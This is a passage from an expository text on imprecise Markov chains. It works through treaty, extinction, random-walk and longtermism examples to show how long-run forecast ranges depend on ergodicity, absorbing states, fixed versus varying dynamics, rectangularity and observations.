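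The coefficient of ergodicity can be defined in more than one way for an imprecise chain. Škulj (2016), in *Perturbation bounds and degree of imprecision for uniquely convergent imprecise Markov chains*, uses the weak coefficient of ergodicity, ρ, which is the largest difference the present state can make to the upper expectation, one step ahead, of a payoff between 0 and 1. For the treaty this is 0.865 − 0.235 = 0.63, equal to r. Hartfiel's uniform coefficient is the largest ordinary coefficient of any allowed transition matrix, here 0.865 − 0.135 = 0.73. The bounds converge to a limit independent of the start exactly when the weak coefficient, taken over some number of steps, is below 1.

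The weak coefficient can be low because the system mixes quickly, or because the forecaster knows too little about its transitions to make use of the present state. If nothing is known about the transitions, the weak coefficient is 0, because the upper expectation is the same from every state, but the uniform coefficient is 1. Contamination likewise lowers the treaty's weak coefficient from 0.7 to 0.63.

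Škulj therefore combines ρ with a measure of how much imprecision each step adds. He defines the degree of imprecision after n steps, Iₙ, as the largest width of any event. If δ is the largest width that one step can produce from a known state, then

Iₙ ≤ ρⁿI₀ + δ(1 + ρ + … + ρⁿ⁻¹),

and if ρ is below 1, the long-run degree of imprecision is at most δ/(1 − ρ). The term ρⁿI₀ is what remains of the initial imprecision, and the rest is what the steps have added since. If ρ is 1 for a single step but falls below 1 over m steps, a similar bound holds, with m times δ on top and the m-step coefficient below.

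For the treaty, δ is 0.1 and the bound is exact. The treaty example also shows that a range can narrow even when the dynamics are imprecise. If a forecaster starts with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9 that the treaty is in force, the range is 0.3 wide. Its width falls to 0.289 after a year and then towards 0.27. If the forecaster starts in total ignorance, the width falls from 1 to 0.73 after a year, and the long-run range is the same as for someone who knew the starting state for certain.

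With more states the bound can be too loose to help. Škulj gives a three-state example in which ρ is 0.67 and the most imprecise one-step range has a width of 0.34. The bound on the long-run width is then 0.34/0.33, or 1.03, but no width can exceed 1. Backward recursion shows that the widest range levels off at about 0.35. The bound is so much higher because it combines the most imprecise state with the slowest possible forgetting at every step, while the system spends part of its time in states whose next step is better known.

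Škulj also bounds the effect of getting the credal sets slightly wrong. If the one-step upper expectations of two imprecise chains differ by at most D, their long-run upper expectations differ by at most D/(1 − ρ). Suppose the upper ends of the treaty's yearly ranges should have been 0.875 and 0.245, each 0.01 higher. The long-run upper bound then rises by 0.01/0.37, or about 0.027, from 0.635 to 0.662. Small errors can therefore still be magnified when ranges replace single probabilities, because someone has to choose the ends of the ranges.

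The coefficient can be hard to calculate. Hermans and de Cooman note that no efficient algorithm for it was known, and that one may have to check a very large number of steps before it falls below 1. For fifty states, the worst case is 180,180 steps. Their own test checks which states can follow which, and needs at most 99 applications of the upper transition operator for a system of that size. It shows whether the bounds settle, but not how fast they do so or how far apart they end up.

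### What levelling off costs

The mixing that limits the width of the range also makes the present matter less to the forecast. Up to three years ahead, the range for a treaty in force today lies entirely above the range for one that has lapsed. The two begin to overlap in the fourth year. By the tenth, they are 0.371 to 0.639 and 0.361 to 0.629, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the forecaster's beliefs about how treaties in general enter and leave force, rather than on whether this one is in force today.

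Narrowing the credal sets would not restore this information. With ε = 0, the treaty forecast converges to exactly 0.5 from either starting state, which is precise but gives no information about this particular treaty. In the very persistent system, by contrast, the present remains a good guide for some time. Ten steps from a known start in a, the probability of a is still between 0.863 and 0.955. But the same persistence eventually lets the interval grow to a width of 0.50.

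The bounds so far concern the state on one late date. A forecaster can sometimes do better by asking what share of the time the system spends in a state over a long period. T'Joens and De Bock (2020), in *Limit Behaviour of Upper and Lower Expected Time Averages*, prove that bounds on such averages converge to values that don't depend on where the system starts, under a considerably weaker condition than bounds on a single late state require. People often use the late-state bounds to approximate those on the averages, but T'Joens and De Bock (2021), in *Average Behaviour in Discrete-Time Imprecise Markov Chains*, show that calculating bounds on the averages directly can give much tighter results.

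For the treaty, the range for the long-run share of years in force is no narrower than the range for a single late date. The same yearly probabilities maximize both quantities, so the share is again between 0.365 and 0.635. The range narrows much more for systems that alternate. In the alternating example of de Cooman and colleagues, the range for a single late date has a width of 0.27, but the long-run share of time in a is between 0.469 and 0.531. With the perfect cycle and ε = 0.1, the forecaster eventually knows nothing about the state on any given date, yet the share of time in a stays between 0.474 and 0.526. A missed switch can change the state on every later date, but it adds only one step to the time spent in a.

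## What if a change can never be undone, or growth never levels off?

The treaty forecast levels off because treaties in the example both lapse and return, so the starting state matters less each year. An extinct species does not return, and an economy keeps last year's growth. In such systems, uncertainty may peak and then disappear, stay forever at a level that depends partly on early events, or grow without limit.

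### One state that the system cannot leave

A system can enter an absorbing state, such as extinction, but never leave it. Suppose a forecaster knows only that a species' hazard, its probability of dying out at each step, is between 0.005 and 0.05. The probability that the species survives n steps is then between 0.95ⁿ and 0.995ⁿ.

| Steps | Lowest probability of survival | Highest probability of survival | Width |
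|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 200 | nearly 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 500 | nearly 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The width peaks near step 50 and then shrinks. Whatever the hazard is, the species has probably survived the early steps and has almost certainly died out after 500, so the hazard matters most in between. This chain meets the condition of the convergence theorem, and its limit is a single value because extinction is certain. Only the date is uncertain, and the expected time until extinction is between 20 and 200 steps.

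The maximum width depends almost entirely on the ratio between the highest and lowest hazard. If both hazards are ten times smaller, the peak moves to about step 510, but the maximum width is still 0.70. Making the species safer in this way therefore delays the period of greatest uncertainty without reducing that uncertainty. The maximum width is about 0.25 for a ratio of 2 and about 0.95 for a ratio of 100.

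All this requires a minimum hazard above zero. If the hazard might be zero, the forecast ends in total ignorance, as it does for a treaty that might never lapse and cannot be revived once it has. Sangalli, Quaeghebeur and Krak (2026), in *Relation between Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains*, prove a general result for chains with finitely many states and separately specified rows. The lower probability of ever reaching a given state is 1 exactly when the upper expected time to reach it is finite. So a forecaster who is sure that extinction will eventually happen must also accept a finite limit on the expected wait. Even a minimum hazard of 0.0001 is enough, since it limits the expected wait to 10,000 steps.

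The contamination model can wrongly treat a permanent change as reversible. Suppose the best model has an extinction hazard of 0.02 per step and the forecaster gives total ignorance a weight of 0.01. If that ignorance also applies to the extinct state, an extinct species can return with a probability of up to 0.01 per step, and the long-run probability that the species exists ranges from 0 to 0.34. If the ignorance applies only to the surviving state, the hazard lies between 0.0198 and 0.0298, and the long-run probability is 0. A forecaster who is certain that a change is permanent therefore has to exclude models that allow reversal from the credal set.

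When a system is certain to die out eventually, it is more useful to ask what it looks like if it has survived so far. *Imprecise Markov Chains with an Absorbing State* (Crossman, Coolen-Schrijner and colleagues, 2009) studies an example that can be read as a population with three possible sizes. At each step, a population of the smallest size dies out with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and otherwise grows to the middle size. A population of the middle size shrinks with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, and otherwise grows to the largest size. A population of the largest size shrinks with a probability between 0.67 and 0.73, and otherwise stays the same size.

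Extinction is certain in this example, whether the probabilities are constant or vary within their ranges. Crossman and colleagues show that the set of possible distributions over the three sizes, given survival, converges to a limit that doesn't depend on the starting size. If the probabilities are constant, their numbers imply that a population that has survived for a long time has a probability between 0.22 and 0.29 of being at its smallest size, and an overall hazard between 0.022 and 0.087 per step. The ranges are wider if the probabilities can vary, but they don't become uninformative, which Crossman and colleagues say one might have feared.

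### Two states that the system cannot leave

Now suppose a system is undecided between two permanent outcomes, one good and one bad. At each step it enters the good state with a probability g between 0.01 and 0.03, and the bad state with a probability b in the same range. Let p be the probability that it eventually ends up in the good state. Either it enters that state at the next step, or it remains undecided and faces the same prospects again, so

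p = g + (1 − g − b)p, which gives p = g/(g + b).

The probability of eventually reaching the good state is at most 0.03/0.04 = 0.75 and at least 0.01/0.04 = 0.25. The probability of being there is between 0.08 and 0.25 after 10 steps, between 0.22 and 0.65 after 50, and between 0.25 and 0.74 after 100. The width of this range keeps growing towards 0.5. As in the extinction example, the system is certain to end up in a permanent state, but here the forecaster doesn't know which one.

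Slowing the system down does not narrow the eventual range. If both probabilities lie between 0.001 and 0.003, the system takes about ten times as long to settle, but the range is still 0.25 to 0.75. Only better knowledge of the ratio between g and b narrows it. If the forecaster knew that both were within 10% of 0.02, the range would be 0.45 to 0.55. If the forecaster also knew that g and b were equal at every step, the eventual value would be exactly one half, even if the pace were uncertain.

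The convergence theorem of de Cooman and colleagues does not cover this chain, because the system cannot get from either permanent state to the other. The bounds still settle, but at values that depend on the starting state: 1 from the good state, 0 from the bad state, and 0.25 to 0.75 from the undecided state. A forecaster who doesn't know which of the three states the system is in today will be just as ignorant about the distant future. In the treaty example, the long-run bounds are 0.27 apart even for a forecaster who knows nothing about the present.

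Letting the unknown probabilities change from step to step does not widen the range for eventual outcomes. In *Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains*, Krak, T'Joens and De Bock (2019) prove that the bounds on the probability that a system ever reaches a given state, and on the expected time to reach it, are the same whether the transition probabilities are unknown constants, vary over time, or depend on the whole history.

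A second permanent state also makes upper probabilities harder to interpret, because the upper probability of success can be 1 even when no allowed model makes success certain. In an example from Sangalli and colleagues, a waiting system moves to a target state with probability 1/n and to a trap with probability 1/n², where n may be any whole number from 2 upwards. Its probability of ever reaching the target is n/(n + 1), which gets arbitrarily close to 1 as n grows, so the upper probability is 1. But every allowed model either carries some risk of the trap or never moves to the target, so even the lower expected time to reach the target is infinite.

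Early events matter so much in a chain like this because nothing later can erase them. Suppose someone shifts a probability of 0.01 from the bad state to the good one at the first step. The probability of the good state is then 0.01 higher at every later date. In the treaty example, by contrast, the same shift in the first year would lose at least 27% of its remaining effect each year, leaving less than a twentieth after ten years.

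The same intervention at step 100 matters only if the system is still undecided, which has a probability between 0.002 and 0.14. The forecaster can therefore be sure that acting at once does at least seven times as much good as waiting until then, even though they can give only a wide range for the eventual outcome.

### Quantities that accumulate

A range of probabilities can never be wider than 1, but incomes, populations and temperatures have no such limit built into the mathematics.

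An economy that grows by 1% a year is 2.7 times as large after a century, and one that grows by 3% is 19 times as large. After ten years, the higher forecast is only about 1.2 times the lower one, but after a century it is 7 times the lower one, and after two centuries 50 times. The ratio doubles about every 35 years. The time needed to reach a given size is also uncertain, but the longer estimate stays about 3 times the shorter one whatever the size. For example, the economy would take between 78 and 231 years to reach ten times its present size.

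Chance fluctuations contribute much less to the uncertainty, because good and bad years partly cancel. Suppose growth also varies randomly from year to year, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. After a century, these fluctuations typically move the result up or down by a factor of about 1.2. Because the average growth rate is unknown, the result could also be a factor of 2.7 above or below the middle of the range.

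A random walk shows the same effect more simply. At each step, a quantity changes by a random amount whose standard deviation is 1 and whose mean, called the drift, lies between −0.05 and 0.05. After T steps, the mean total change could be anywhere within ±0.05T, while the standard deviation due to chance is √T. The two are equal after 400 steps. The last column below assumes that the steps follow a normal distribution.

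| Steps | Range of means | Standard deviation due to chance | Probability of ending above the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.05 | 1 | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| 100 | ±5 | 10 | 0.31 to 0.69 |
| 400 | ±20 | 20 | 0.16 to 0.84 |
| 1,600 | ±80 | 40 | 0.02 to 0.98 |
| 10,000 | ±500 | 100 | nearly 0 to nearly 1 |

The drift is almost negligible over one step, but after 10,000 steps the forecaster cannot say whether the quantity has gone up or down. Uncertainty about the standard deviation does less harm. If the standard deviation is between 0.8 and 1.2 per step, the spread due to chance after 400 steps is between 16 and 24, and this range widens only with the square root of time.

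If the quantity tends to return to some normal level, the range of means eventually levels off. For example, if the quantity loses 1% of its value at each step before the next change, the range levels off at ±5 (0.05/0.01), through the same balance as in the treaty example. Whether the drift matters over a long horizon therefore depends heavily on whether anything pulls the quantity back, and a weak pull may be hard to detect in a short record.

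If the drift is constant, past data could narrow the range, but only slowly. A record of T steps gives an estimate of the drift with a standard error of 1/√T. The forecaster has to know the drift to within about 1/√T to keep doubt about it from exceeding chance variation over the next T steps, so the record has to be roughly as long as the forecast.

In *Ambiguity, Risk, and Asset Returns in Continuous Time*, Chen and Epstein (2002) model investors who are uncertain about the drift of Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk. In a case they call κ-ignorance, the drift can change from moment to moment, taking any value between −κ and κ, and may depend on what has happened so far. They compare this to drawing balls from urns. Someone who keeps drawing from one urn, replacing each ball, will eventually learn what it contains. But if every draw comes from a new urn with unknown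 contents, earlier draws may reveal little about the next one. The range for the drift therefore need not shrink as the record grows.

Chen and Epstein assume investors judge a prospect by its lowest expected utility over the whole set of models. In their formula for steadily growing consumption, the penalty for risk is proportional to the square of volatility, while the penalty for not knowing the drift is proportional to volatility itself. Halving volatility cuts the first penalty to a quarter but the second only to a half, so doubt about the drift can still matter when risk is small. They suggest this might help explain why shares have returned so much more than safe assets, since dislike of risk alone would have to be implausibly strong to explain the difference.

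Chen and Epstein's model keeps volatility precise because its assumptions require all the models under consideration to agree on which paths are possible. In continuous time, even a short stretch of a path reveals its volatility exactly, so models with different volatilities imply different sets of possible paths. *Ambiguous volatility and asset pricing in continuous time* (Epstein and Ji, 2013) drops this restriction and allows ranges for both drift and volatility. Investors can then no longer hedge perfectly, and hedging arguments give only a range for an asset's price.

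### How long can a difference last?

Arguments about the far future often involve both permanence and growth. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do now depends mainly on how our actions might affect the very distant future. An obvious objection is that we cannot predict such effects. Tarsney examines this objection in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* by comparing two ways to spend a million dollars. Spending it on public health in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending it on research to reduce the risk of human extinction would, on a deliberately low estimate, raise the probability that civilization survives the next thousand years by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

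The benefit of humanity surviving those first thousand years lasts only until an event makes that survival irrelevant. Tarsney calls this an exogenous nullifying event. It can be negative, meaning a later catastrophe that destroys civilization anyway, or positive, meaning the rise of another civilization that would have taken humanity's place. If such events happen at a combined rate r per year, the probability that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). The expected benefit at that date is multiplied by this probability, so r works like a discount rate.

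e^(−rt) measures how much of the starting state's influence remains, just as 0.7ᵗ does for the treaty's best model. Positive and negative events both contribute to r because a difference persists only if neither state easily turns into the other. A permanent difference would have r = 0.

Tarsney calculates the expected benefit for many values of r. In one version of the model, civilization spreads to other stars from 3022, so the benefit grows roughly with the cube of time. In the other, civilization stays on Earth and the yearly benefit is constant. The table shows the value of the research as a multiple of that of the public health programme.

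| Nullifying events per year (r) | Civilization spreads to the stars | Civilization stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 33,000 | 0.0012 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 47 million | 0.012 |

The research does more good if r is below 0.000135 in the first version, or below 0.000000012 in the second. Tarsney is reasonably confident that r is less than 0.01, but sees no clear reason to exclude values as low as 10⁻²⁰. Data on existing civilizations hardly constrain r, since humanity is the only known example.

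Suppose a forecaster can say only that r is between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³. Ten thousand years after the starting date, the probability that the difference still matters is between 0.00005 and 0.99. As in the extinction example, this range eventually shrinks toward zero, because every difference is nullified in the end. But if civilization spreads, the amount at stake grows in the meantime, and the total benefit is between 0.00034 and 47 million times that of public health. In parts of this range, reducing r by a factor of ten makes the benefit ten thousand times larger. The forecaster therefore cannot tell which grant does more good, even if every other number in the model is correct.

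Tarsney avoids this result by assuming that one can assign precise probabilities. If civilization has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of spreading to the stars, and in that case r has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of being 10⁻⁶ or less, the research is worth at least 47 times as much as the public health programme. The argument needs only these minimum probabilities, so it also works for a credal set that has them as its lower probabilities. A range for r alone doesn't guarantee such a minimum, because all the probability could be at 10⁻³.

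The disagreement is therefore about whether the evidence supports a very small lower probability. The research breaks even if the lower probability that civilization spreads and r is at most 10⁻⁶ is only about 2 in 100 million, but it is hard to see what evidence could distinguish that from a number a thousand times smaller. Tarsney also worries that this kind of reasoning may be fanatical, because it lets tiny probabilities of enormous benefits decide the matter. Such probabilities cannot decide it to the same extent if civilization stays on Earth, because with Tarsney's low estimates for the other quantities, the research is then worth at most six times as much as public health, even if r is zero.

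## Does it matter whether the unknown dynamics are fixed or can vary?

A treaty in force stays in force for another year with a probability between 0.765 and 0.865. That probability may be a single unknown value that is the same every year, or it may vary from year to year within the range. The difference is irrelevant for some forecasts, but for others it determines whether the long-run range is narrow or wide.

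### Three readings of the same ranges

Call a complete set of transition probabilities, with one distribution for each present state, a law. T'Joens and De Bock distinguish three readings of the same ranges and name each after an independence assumption:

- Under repetition independence, one law holds at every step, but the forecaster doesn't know which.
- Under complete independence, the law may differ from step to step, but it cannot depend on the system's past. Hartfiel's set-chains work this way.
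- Under epistemic irrelevance, the law may depend on the whole history. The name refers to the forecaster's beliefs: for someone who knows the present state, the earlier history doesn't change the ranges, though it may change the true probabilities.

Each reading allows everything that the ones above it allow, so moving down the list can widen a range but never narrow it.

In economics, Epstein and Schneider (2003) draw a similar distinction in *IID*, between experiments that are identical and experiments that are only indistinguishable. (The title stands for "independently and indistinguishably distributed", instead of the usual "independently and identically distributed".) With Chen and Epstein's urns, repeated draws from one urn are identical experiments, while draws from a new urn each time are only indistinguishable. Epstein and Schneider argue that the ordinary Bayesian model cannot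 express this distinction, while a model with sets of probabilities can.

History dependence makes no difference for the state on a single date, because knowing how the system reached its present state doesn't change the backward calculation. History can matter when a question links several dates. In the earlier two-step example, the upper probability of ending up in the other state was 0.19 with history dependence and 0.18 without it. A fixed law also gives 0.18.

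The fixed-law reading allows the fewest models, but it is usually the hardest to calculate with. The backward calculation doesn't require the same value every year, so it may use 0.865 for one year and 0.765 for the next. T'Joens and De Bock note that no comparable recursion is known for fixed laws and that there are almost no efficient methods. With two states, however, one can work out the answer by hand.

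### A system that lasts and a system that alternates

For the treaty, the long-run range is the same whether the law is fixed or varies. The backward calculation for the upper bound uses the same probabilities every year, 0.865 after a year in force and 0.235 after a lapse, so a fixed law can reach that bound. The treaty's long-run probability x of being in force under this law satisfies x = 0.865x + 0.235(1 − x), which gives x = 0.635. The lowest probabilities give the lower bound, 0.365, in the same way.

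In the alternating system of de Cooman and colleagues, the best model switches state with probability 0.85. The probability that a comes next is between 0.135 and 0.235 if the system is in a, and between 0.765 and 0.865 if it is in b. If the law is fixed, the long-run probability x of being in a is at most 0.531, the solution of x = 0.235x + 0.865(1 − x), and at least 0.469. If the law can vary, the range is still 0.365 to 0.635, more than four times as wide as the range for a fixed law.

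The backward calculation explains the extra width. The ticket in the table pays 1 if the system is in state a on the final date.

| Steps to go | Upper value in a | Upper value in b | Picks for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.235 | 0.865 | highest probabilities of a |
| 2 | 0.780 | 0.383 | lowest probabilities of a |
| 3 | 0.476 | 0.726 | highest probabilities of a |

One step before the end, b is the better state, because the system will probably switch. Two steps before the end, a is better. The worst case therefore has to change law at every step, pushing the system towards a and b in turn. If this continues indefinitely, the probability of a alternates between 0.635 and 0.365. No fixed law can produce this, because it pushes the same way at every step, and the system's tendency to switch then cancels most of the effect.

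Such a law is more plausible for some systems than for others. It would need an outside influence that changes as often as the system does and at the right times, such as a seasonal influence on a system that changes sides every season. If the law can change only once, the long-run range is 0.431 to 0.569, and if it can change twice, the range is 0.406 to 0.594. Even a little variation therefore widens the range noticeably, but a forecaster who can rule out frequent changes can use a narrower range than if the law could vary freely.

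The range also develops differently under the two readings. If the system starts from a, the range under a varying law is 0.1 wide after one step and 0.163 after two, and then grows towards 0.27. Under a fixed law, it grows from 0.1 to 0.126 after two steps and then shrinks to 0.061. At first the forecaster doesn't know how quickly the system will lose its regular pattern, but this matters less once enough time has passed for that to happen under every allowed law.

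T'Joens and De Bock give a more extreme example. State b always leads to a, but nothing is known about what follows a. Suppose the system starts in b. To be in b again three steps later, it must go to a, stay there once and then leave. A varying law can make it certain to stay at the second step and certain to leave at the third, so the upper probability is 1. If the law is fixed and the probability of staying in a is p, the probability of being in b after three steps is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. For any larger odd number of steps, the probability is at most 1/2 under a fixed law, but a varying law can still make it 1.

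### Averages over time

The system in that last example can be in b at most half the time, because every visit to b is followed by one to a. This bound on the average holds under all three readings, and it is informative even where the upper probability of being in b at a single late date is 1.

In the alternating system, too, a law that keeps changing direction does not move the long-run average further than a fixed law can. The probability of being in a swings between 0.635 and 0.365, which averages to one half, whereas the fixed law that always favours a keeps the system there 53.1% of the time. No law can do better, because being in a now always leads to more expected time in a than being in b now. It adds one step to the count immediately, makes a less likely at the next step, more likely at the one after, and so on. The total advantage is 1 − 0.63 + 0.63² − …, which approaches 0.61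 and stays positive however many steps remain, so favouring a is best at every step. The long-run share of time in a is therefore between 0.469 and 0.531 whether or not the law can vary.

T'Joens and De Bock prove that this holds in general. Their earlier work dealt only with varying laws, because nobody had yet worked out when chains with an unknown fixed law converge. In the later paper, they show that bounds on the expected average converge under the same condition, and to the same limits, for all three readings. They prove this by finding a ranking of states that stays the same over time, and therefore a single law that comes arbitrarily close to the worst case at every step.

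The condition is the same as the one for regularly absorbing chains, except that it allows strict cycles, so a system that strictly alternates between a and b meets it. The probability that the system is in a on a given date does not converge, but the share of time it spends in a approaches one half.

T'Joens and De Bock conclude that anyone interested in long-run averages needn't work out which independence assumption is right. This is good advice for questions about how much of the time something will be the case, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a treaty will be in force on the day a war breaks out.

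Whether the unknown dynamics are fixed or can vary also makes no difference to how long a system takes to reach a given state. Krak and colleagues proved this for chains that move in steps, and *Hitting Times for Continuous-Time Imprecise-Markov Chains* (2022) proves it for expected times in systems that can change state at any moment.

| Question | Fixed law | Law varies by step | Law depends on history |
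|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty: probability of a on a late date | 0.365 to 0.635 | same | same |
| Alternating system: probability of a on a late date | 0.469 to 0.531 | 0.365 to 0.635 | 0.365 to 0.635 |
| Alternating system: long-run share of time in a | 0.469 to 0.531 | same | same |
| Treaty: expected years until the first lapse | 4.3 to 7.4 | same | same |
| Two-step example: upper probability of ending on the other side | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

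### Rectangular sets and adversaries

All these comparisons let the probabilities out of one state vary separately from those out of another. Škulj calls such rows separately specified, and the planning literature usually calls this property rectangularity.

That literature studies Markov decision processes, which are Markov chains in which someone chooses an action and collects a reward at each step. In a robust Markov decision process, the planner knows only a set of possible laws and wants a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that does as well as possible in the worst case. Researchers often imagine that an adversary chooses the worst case. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines a set of laws as s-rectangular if it is a Cartesian product with one factor for each state. The adversary can then choose the transition probabilities out of each state without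 restricting the choice at other states. A stricter condition, sa-rectangularity, requires a separate factor for each pair of state and action. If an unknown parameter affects the transitions out of two different states, the set is usually not s-rectangular.

Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, distinguish between static and dynamic adversaries. A static adversary corresponds to a fixed law, which it chooses in advance and uses at every visit to a state. A dynamic adversary corresponds to a history-dependent law, because it may choose again at every step based on everything that has happened so far.

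Planners mostly care about discounted totals, in which each reward counts for a little less than the one a step earlier. Grand-Clément shows that if the set is rectangular and the policy depends only on the present state, an adversary who must keep the dynamics fixed can do as much harm to such a total as one who can vary them. As with averages, the adversary's ranking of the states doesn't change with the date, so the same law is worst every time.

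This is consistent with the alternating system, where varying the law did widen the range. A ticket that pays on a single date makes the ranking of the states depend on how many steps remain. To fit such a problem into the theory, we treat "a in year 49" and "a in year 50" as different states. Rectangularity then allows different probabilities for each, so a law that is fixed for the enlarged system can vary from year to year in the original one. A modeller who includes the date in the state therefore allows for varying dynamics, perhaps without noticing.

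Without rectangularity, the adversaries can differ even on discounted totals. In an example from Grand-Clément, a system with two states earns a reward of 1 whenever it doesn't change state. Under the law, the next state's distribution doesn't depend on the present state. A dynamic adversary can make the system change state every period, so it never earns anything. A static adversary can't, because any fixed distribution sometimes picks the same state twice in a row.

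The rectangular extension, or hull, of a set is the smallest rectangular set that contains it. One forms it by combining the possible distributions out of each state in every possible way. In Grand-Clément's example, the extension contains a law that always switches, so even a static adversary could reduce the reward to zero. More generally, if the adversary sees the current state before choosing, only the probabilities out of that state matter at that moment. Links with other states no longer restrict the choice, so the planner effectively faces the extension, whatever the original set was.

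The extension can add a great deal of uncertainty. Suppose again that the forecaster is sure that treaties and lapses are equally persistent, but knows only that the probability of staying in the same state is between 0.765 and 0.865. The long-run probability that the treaty is in force is then exactly one half, even if their shared persistence changes from year to year. The rectangular extension ignores the link between the two states, which widens the long-run range from that single value to 0.365 to 0.635, as in the original example.

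There are still practical reasons to ignore such links. Grand-Clément shows that even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be as hard as deciding whether a road network has a round trip that visits every town exactly once, a problem for which no fast general method is known. He also proves that planning one step at a time gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, starting point and discounting only if the set, together with all weighted averages of its members, is s-rectangular. Some problems without rectangularity may still be easy.

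But rectangularity doesn't always make the two adversaries equivalent. Ganguly and Ghosh study planners who must also keep another total, such as a measure of safety, above a threshold. The best action may then depend on how much of that total the planner has already accumulated, and a dynamic adversary can respond to that amount. They give a policy that just meets the threshold against a static adversary but misses it against a dynamic one. Any policy that meets the threshold against the dynamic adversary also meets it against the static one, so planning for the dynamic adversary is safer but may be stricter than necessary.

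### Consistent plans and their price

Another argument for rectangularity comes from economics. Suppose the forecaster who believes in equal persistence gives a 50% chance that a treaty is in force today, and will soon learn whether it is. A ticket pays 1 if the treaty is in force a year from now. Its expected value is 0.5s + 0.5(1 − s) = 0.5 for any persistence s. Another contract pays 0.78 if the forecaster learns that the treaty is in force today and 0.15 if it has lapsed, so its expected value is 0.465. Someone who follows the maximin rule, which picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest, prefers the ticket.

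Once the news arrives, the forecaster prefers the contract whether or not the treaty is still in force. If it is in force, the ticket's lowest expected value is 0.765, compared with 0.78 for the contract. If it has lapsed, the ticket's lowest expected value is 0.135, compared with 0.15 for the contract. The forecaster therefore prefers the ticket now but knows that they will later want to exchange it. Economists call this a failure of dynamic consistency. It happens because high persistence makes the ticket more valuable in one case and less valuable in the other. These effects cancel before the news, but only one of them applies afterward.

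Epstein and Schneider (2003), in the paper to which *IID* is a companion, prove that people who judge options by their lowest expected utility avoid this, and have dynamically consistent preferences, if and only if each set of probabilities is rectangular and they update every member by Bayes' rule. With the rectangular extension, the ticket's lowest value in advance is 0.5 × 0.765 + 0.5 × 0.135 = 0.45, so the forecaster chooses the contract from the start and has no reason to change their mind. But they can now say only that the ticket is worth between 0.45 and 0.55, even though their original beliefs implied exactly 0.5. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) traces a version of the condition to Sarin and Wakker in 1998, and shows that it is enough to make the best worst-case plan agree with the choices one would make after updating.

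Whether this is a good reason to widen one's beliefs is debatable. The forecaster has gained consistency by giving up something they were sure of, and they could instead keep their beliefs and commit to the original plan, if some way of doing so exists. Consistency also has implications beyond beliefs. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2023) shows that, under standard assumptions, if a person values plans recursively, from each period to the one before, their aversion to unknown odds must stay the same when all their prospects improve by an equal amount of utility. In games with several players, *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014) gives an example in which restricting each player to rectangular beliefs about the others cannot guarantee consistent plans.

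Rectangularity in this sense also depends on what the forecaster will learn and when. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) criticizes statisticians for often calling a set rectangular without saying relative to which sequence of information, since a set can be rectangular relative to one sequence and not to another. If the forecaster in a long forecast will learn nothing before the ticket pays out, they will have no later occasion to change their mind, so the argument from consistency gives them no reason to replace 0.5 with a range. They may still have reason to use the rectangular extension, either because they doubt that the two kinds of persistence are linked or because they cannot calculate the bounds without it. If they use it only to make the calculation possible, some of the width they report comes from the method and not from what they believe about treaties.

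## Do observations always narrow the range?

When a forecaster finds out for certain whether the treaty is in force, the width of the range drops to zero. It then grows as before and passes 0.2 in the third year, so keeping it below 0.2 requires checking every two years. The treaty's range never gets as wide as 0.3, so a forecaster who accepts that width doesn't need to check at all.

| System | ε | Long-run width without looking | Longest gap between looks that keeps the width below 0.2 |
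|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 0.1 | 0.27 | 2 steps |
| Memoryless system | 0.1 | 0.1 | no looks needed |
| Perfect two-step cycle | 0.01 | 1 | 22 steps |
| Very persistent system | 0.01 | 0.50 | 25 steps |

In the perfect cycle, a forecaster who never observes the state ends up totally ignorant of it, but each step adds so little width that one observation every 22 steps is enough. If observations arrive late, they must be more frequent. For example, if news about the treaty takes a year to arrive, the forecaster needs a report every year to keep the width below 0.2.

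An imperfect observation can also narrow the range if the forecaster knows how accurate it is. Ten years after the treaty was last known to be in force, the probability that it still is ranges from 0.371 to 0.639. Suppose an inspector's report is correct with probability 0.9, whether the treaty is in force or has lapsed. The forecaster updates every distribution in the credal set by Bayes' rule. A report that the treaty is in force changes the range to 0.841 to 0.941, and a report that it has lapsed changes it to 0.062 to 0.164. Either way, the width falls from 0.27 to 0.10.

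A surprising report can widen the range. If the probability that the treaty is in force were between 0.02 and 0.1, the same inspector's report that it is in force would move the range to between 0.155 and 0.5. The expected report, that the treaty has lapsed, would narrow the range to between 0.002 and 0.012. This isn't paradoxical because the forecaster, unlike in dilation, can't tell in advance that the report will increase their uncertainty.

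### A sensor of unknown accuracy

Suppose the probability that the treaty is in force is exactly 0.5. A sensor reports whether it is, and its accuracy is the same in both cases, but the forecaster knows only that this accuracy is between 0.1 and 0.9. If the accuracy is α, the probability that the treaty is in force after a report that it is in force is

0.5α / [0.5α + 0.5(1 − α)] = α,

and after a report that it has lapsed, it is 1 − α. Since α can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, so can 1 − α. The range is therefore 0.1 to 0.9 whatever the sensor reports, although before the report it was a single number.

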